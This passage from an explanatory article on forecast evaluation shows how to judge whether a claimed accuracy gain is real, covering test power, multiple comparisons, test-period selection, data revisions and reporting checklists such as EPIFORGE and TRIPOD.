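The network's average lead over the regression is €0.8 a month. Suppose the monthly differences have a standard deviation of 3.0 and are independent. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is then

$$\frac{0.8}{3.0/\sqrt{24}} = 1.3$$

which is short of the usual 1.96. To find how many months a lead of this size would need, the reader sets the statistic to 1.96 and solves for the number of months:

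$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 3.0}{0.8}\right)^2 \approx 54$$

About half of 54-month tests would still miss a true lead of 0.8, because their measured lead would fall below 0.8. Detecting it four times out of five would require about 110 months, or nine years.

Longer horizons make this harder. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine learning with the Phillips curve, gives the formula for Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's small-sample adjustment, which multiplies the statistic by

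$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

where $h$ is the horizon. With 24 forecasts, the factor is 0.98 for forecasts one month ahead but 0.52 for forecasts twelve months ahead, so a statistic of 2.5 at the longer horizon would shrink to 1.3.

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, worked out how large a gain must be to be significant over a test period of a given length. He simulated pairs of equally accurate models and recorded how much their mean squared errors differed by chance. The table converts his results into the smallest reduction in mean squared error that is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

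| Number of test dates | Models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 | Correlation of 0.9, and each model's errors also persist from date to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 41% | 46% |
| 20 | 49% | 29% | 34% |
| 40 | 37% | 21% | 26% |
| 80 | 28% | 15% | 19% |
| 160 | 20% | 11% | 14% |

In the last column, each model's successive errors have a correlation of 0.5. Ashley concluded that a 20% reduction in mean squared error typically needs more than 100 test dates to be statistically significant. Models that make similar errors need fewer dates, because a hard month affects both and largely cancels out of the comparison. Even when the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, a 40-month test requires a 21% reduction. The invented network's mean squared error is only 16% lower than the regression's, over 24 months.

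The Diebold–Mariano test tends to be too cautious when the new model contains the benchmark as a special case, as when a regression adds inputs to the last value. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which introduces a forecasting app, therefore adds the Clark–West test, which is designed for such pairs. The Diebold–Mariano test can also miss a lead confined to part of the test period, and *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) explains that it loses more power as that part gets shorter. The network's lead was mostly confined to four months, so a statistic of 1.3 doesn't rule out a real advantage in shocks. The fluctuation test is better suited to that case, but 24 months is little data for it.

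Researchers can also get different test statistics from the same errors, depending on how they estimate the variance. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), on scoring forecasts of extreme events, compares two estimators and notes that one tends to give smaller statistics, particularly in large samples. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) describes free software that plots how the result changes with this choice. A gain that is significant under only one setting is weak evidence of better accuracy.

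### Counting the choices and looking for later data

*Forecasting (2020)*, a broad review of the field, warns that authors may choose error measures, rival methods or test data that exaggerate a new method's benefits. A reader can count the options the authors had, even without seeing the ones they rejected. Suppose the invented paper reports results for one country from a data source that covers ten, and mentions fitting the network on both five and ten years of data. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, show that researchers can also search over the length of the fitting data until a gain appears.

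Ten countries and two lengths make twenty possible results. The reality check needs the errors from every try, and a reader who doesn't have them can only divide the 5% significance level by twenty. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.02 and the number of months needed for a lead of 0.8 from 54 to about 129.

The *4Cast Lab* researchers measured the effect of this kind of choice on simulated random walks, which no model can truly forecast better than the naive forecast. Each series had 300 observations, with the last 60 held back for testing. Comparing ten models on the test data and reporting the best produced a false success in 32% of the datasets. The researchers also found that a high $R^2$ was not evidence of a good forecast, because repeating the last value already gives a high $R^2$ on a series that wanders far from its starting point.

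Some econometricians think held-out tests deserve more credit than this. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) argue that a needlessly complex model is much less likely to beat a simple benchmark by chance on new data than on the fitting data, because errors in its estimated parameters make its forecasts on new data worse. Researchers would therefore have to try far more models to get a significant win by luck. This is a good reason to prefer a paper with a held-out test, but the test offers less protection against lucky wins when researchers could also choose the country and the dates.

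In the last step, the reader runs the paper's code on the twelve months of 2025. The network's average lead over the regression in those months is €0.1. Over all 36 months it is €0.57, and if the standard deviation is unchanged the statistic is 1.1. The network may be useful in shocks, but the evidence doesn't show that it is better than the regression.

Readers who can't run the code can look for later papers that used the model as a benchmark. Those results may understate the model's accuracy, because the later authors may not have tuned it.

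### When a paper gives only a table

Many authors publish only a table of average errors. If the series is public and the paper gives the test dates, the reader can still calculate the error of a naive forecast. The horizon, units, time step and any rescaling must match the paper's. If the table includes a naive forecast, the reader should reproduce its error first. A match confirms the setup. If the figures differ, the authors may have dropped some dates.

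A table with both MAE and RMSE also allows a rough significance test. Squaring the RMSE and subtracting the squared MAE gives the variance of a model's absolute errors. For the invented paper:

| | RMSE² − MAE² | Standard deviation of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 102.0 − 51.8 = 50.2 | 7.1 |
| Linear regression | 121.0 − 64.0 = 57.0 | 7.5 |

If the two models' absolute errors have a correlation of $r$, the variance of their monthly difference is about $107 - 107r$. With $r$ at 0.92, the standard deviation is 3.0, as in the full calculation. The lead would be significant only if the standard deviation were 2.0 or less, which requires a correlation above 0.96. The reader can't observe the correlation but can judge whether such a high value is plausible for two quite different models.

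If the series is private or the dates are missing, only comparisons within the paper are safe. A forecast plot can't make up for the missing information. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a one-step naive forecast looks convincing on a plot because it is the actual series shifted by one step. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines, but the error is the vertical gap.

### Measuring progress across a literature

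To find out whether a whole field has improved, a researcher can collect the published errors and fit a regression:

$$\ln(\text{error}) = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{year} + \beta_2\,\text{horizon} + \beta_3\ln(\text{test days}) + \beta_4\,\text{shock share} + \beta_5\ln(\text{naive error}) + u_{\text{paper}} + \varepsilon$$

The shock share is the proportion of test dates in a shock period. The researcher should calculate the naive error from the original series, using the same definition for every paper. The term $u_{\text{paper}}$ accounts for similarity between results from the same paper. Because the error is in logarithms, $\beta_1$ is roughly the proportional change in the error per year.

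Suppose $\beta_1$ is −0.05 without the shock share and naive error, and −0.02 with them. Over ten years, these values imply that errors fell by 39% and 18%, respectively. Easier test periods would then account for much of the apparent progress. The solar regression on errors included test length and year but not naive error, so it could not separate real progress from easier test periods.

Even a regression with all these terms compares different models on different dates, and it includes only results that authors chose to publish. If authors have become better at finding favorable dates, $\beta_1$ will overstate progress. A researcher can avoid this problem by testing models from several years on every period, including dates after the newest paper. Nobody then has to estimate how much harder one period was than another. The invented error ratios below show how to read the results, with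 each model's published test in bold.

| Model from | 2014–2015 | 2019–2020 | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | **0.85** | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2021 | 0.84 | **0.78** | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 2025 | 0.83 | 0.83 | **0.70** | 0.84 |

The published ratios fell by 18%, from 0.85 to 0.70. On the 2025–2026 data, which no author had seen, the newest model's error is only 5% below the oldest's. Each model also did best on the test dates used in its own paper. Changing conditions could explain that for one model, but selection is likelier when it happens to all three.

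A comparison is fair only if every model gets the same information. For economic series, this means using the figures available on the forecast date, because statistical offices revise them later. *Forecasting in the Fog* tests each model on both real-time and revised data to measure the difference. Coroneo notes that revisions seriously complicate forecasts of GDP growth but matter much less for inflation.

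A model may also have seen the outcomes in its training data. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) therefore scores each AI model only on questions from after its training cutoff. The questions start in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8 and in May for GPT-6 Astra. These different starting dates make the test periods unequal, which can bias comparisons, so the paper also compares three older models on a common set of 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

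Old models also need the same tuning effort and refitting schedule as new ones, and up-to-date software. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), by Jesús Lago and colleagues, cites nine studies that compared new methods with neural networks built in a toolbox that had been outdated for years. The old toolbox probably made neural networks look worse than they are.

### Checklists and journal rules

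The same paper sets out guidelines for electricity price forecasting. In *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) present EPIFORGE, a checklist for epidemic forecasters that they developed with a panel of 46 experts. The panel rated each proposed item from 1 to 10, and items with an average of at least 8 were added directly to the checklist.

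| Step | Electricity price guidelines | EPIFORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Test dates | At least one year, always the last part of the data | State the time span and justify it |
| Benchmark | Established open-source methods, and MAE relative to the price a week earlier | Compare with a simple model, or a better published one if it exists, and justify the choice |
| Significance | Diebold–Mariano or Giacomini–White test | Suggests a formal test |
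| Choices | Fix the settings before the test and explain how | State how many models the authors considered at each stage |
| Data and code | Share both, and publish the forecasts | Share both or explain why not |

The electricity guidelines cover how to run a test, while EPIFORGE covers only what to report, so a paper with a one-week test could comply with EPIFORGE if its authors justified the length. The electricity guidelines also call for authors to publish their forecasts, which lets later researchers run significance tests against them without rebuilding the model. Day-ahead forecasts cover 24 hours at once, so one option in the guidelines is to combine each day's errors into a single figure before significance testing.

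Lago and colleagues cite 20 papers that tested on only four weeks, 21 that left out well-established competing models and six that used the test data to choose settings. They did not sample papers systematically, so these counts don't show how common each problem is. The review of more recent studies showed that short tests have persisted.

In solar forecasting, *A guideline to solar forecasting research practice* asks for work that is reproducible, operational (useful for running a power grid), probabilistic or physically based, and built on ensembles, with a skill score (ROPES). Its author, Yang, checked 79 papers published between January 2017 and July 2018. Only four were reproducible and 15 were operational, according to AIP's *ROPES* (2019). Because these papers predate the guideline, the counts show how demanding it was, not whether researchers followed it.

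Medical research has more experience with checklists. *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* scored papers against TRIPOD, a 2015 checklist for models that predict patients' outcomes. The median paper met 46.4% of the requirements, and none met them all. The median was 43.9% for 2011–2015 and 46.7% for 2016–2020, so publishing a checklist changed little. Basic testing can be missing too. *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease* found that only three of 19 studies that forecast childhood diarrhea over time reported an explicit test on later dates.

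The *International Journal of Forecasting* has required authors to share data and code since July 2023, unless the editor accepts their reasons for not doing so. According to the International Institute of Forecasters, whose official journal it is, the journal accepts a paper only after someone has rerun the analysis. Authors can correct small deviations, but major discrepancies lead to rejection. The journal reproduces more than 100 papers a year, according to Cardiff University (*Professor Bahman Rostami-Tabar appointed Reproducibility Editor for the International Journal of Forecasting*).

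*Reproducibility in the International Journal of Forecasting* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) lists what authors should submit: the data or instructions for getting them, the code, exact software versions, expected running times and a guide to which script produces each table. Rerunning the code with these materials catches coding errors and copied figures, but not a favorable test period, because the rerun uses the same dates. To check for that, other researchers can use the shared code to run the model on dates the authors did not choose.
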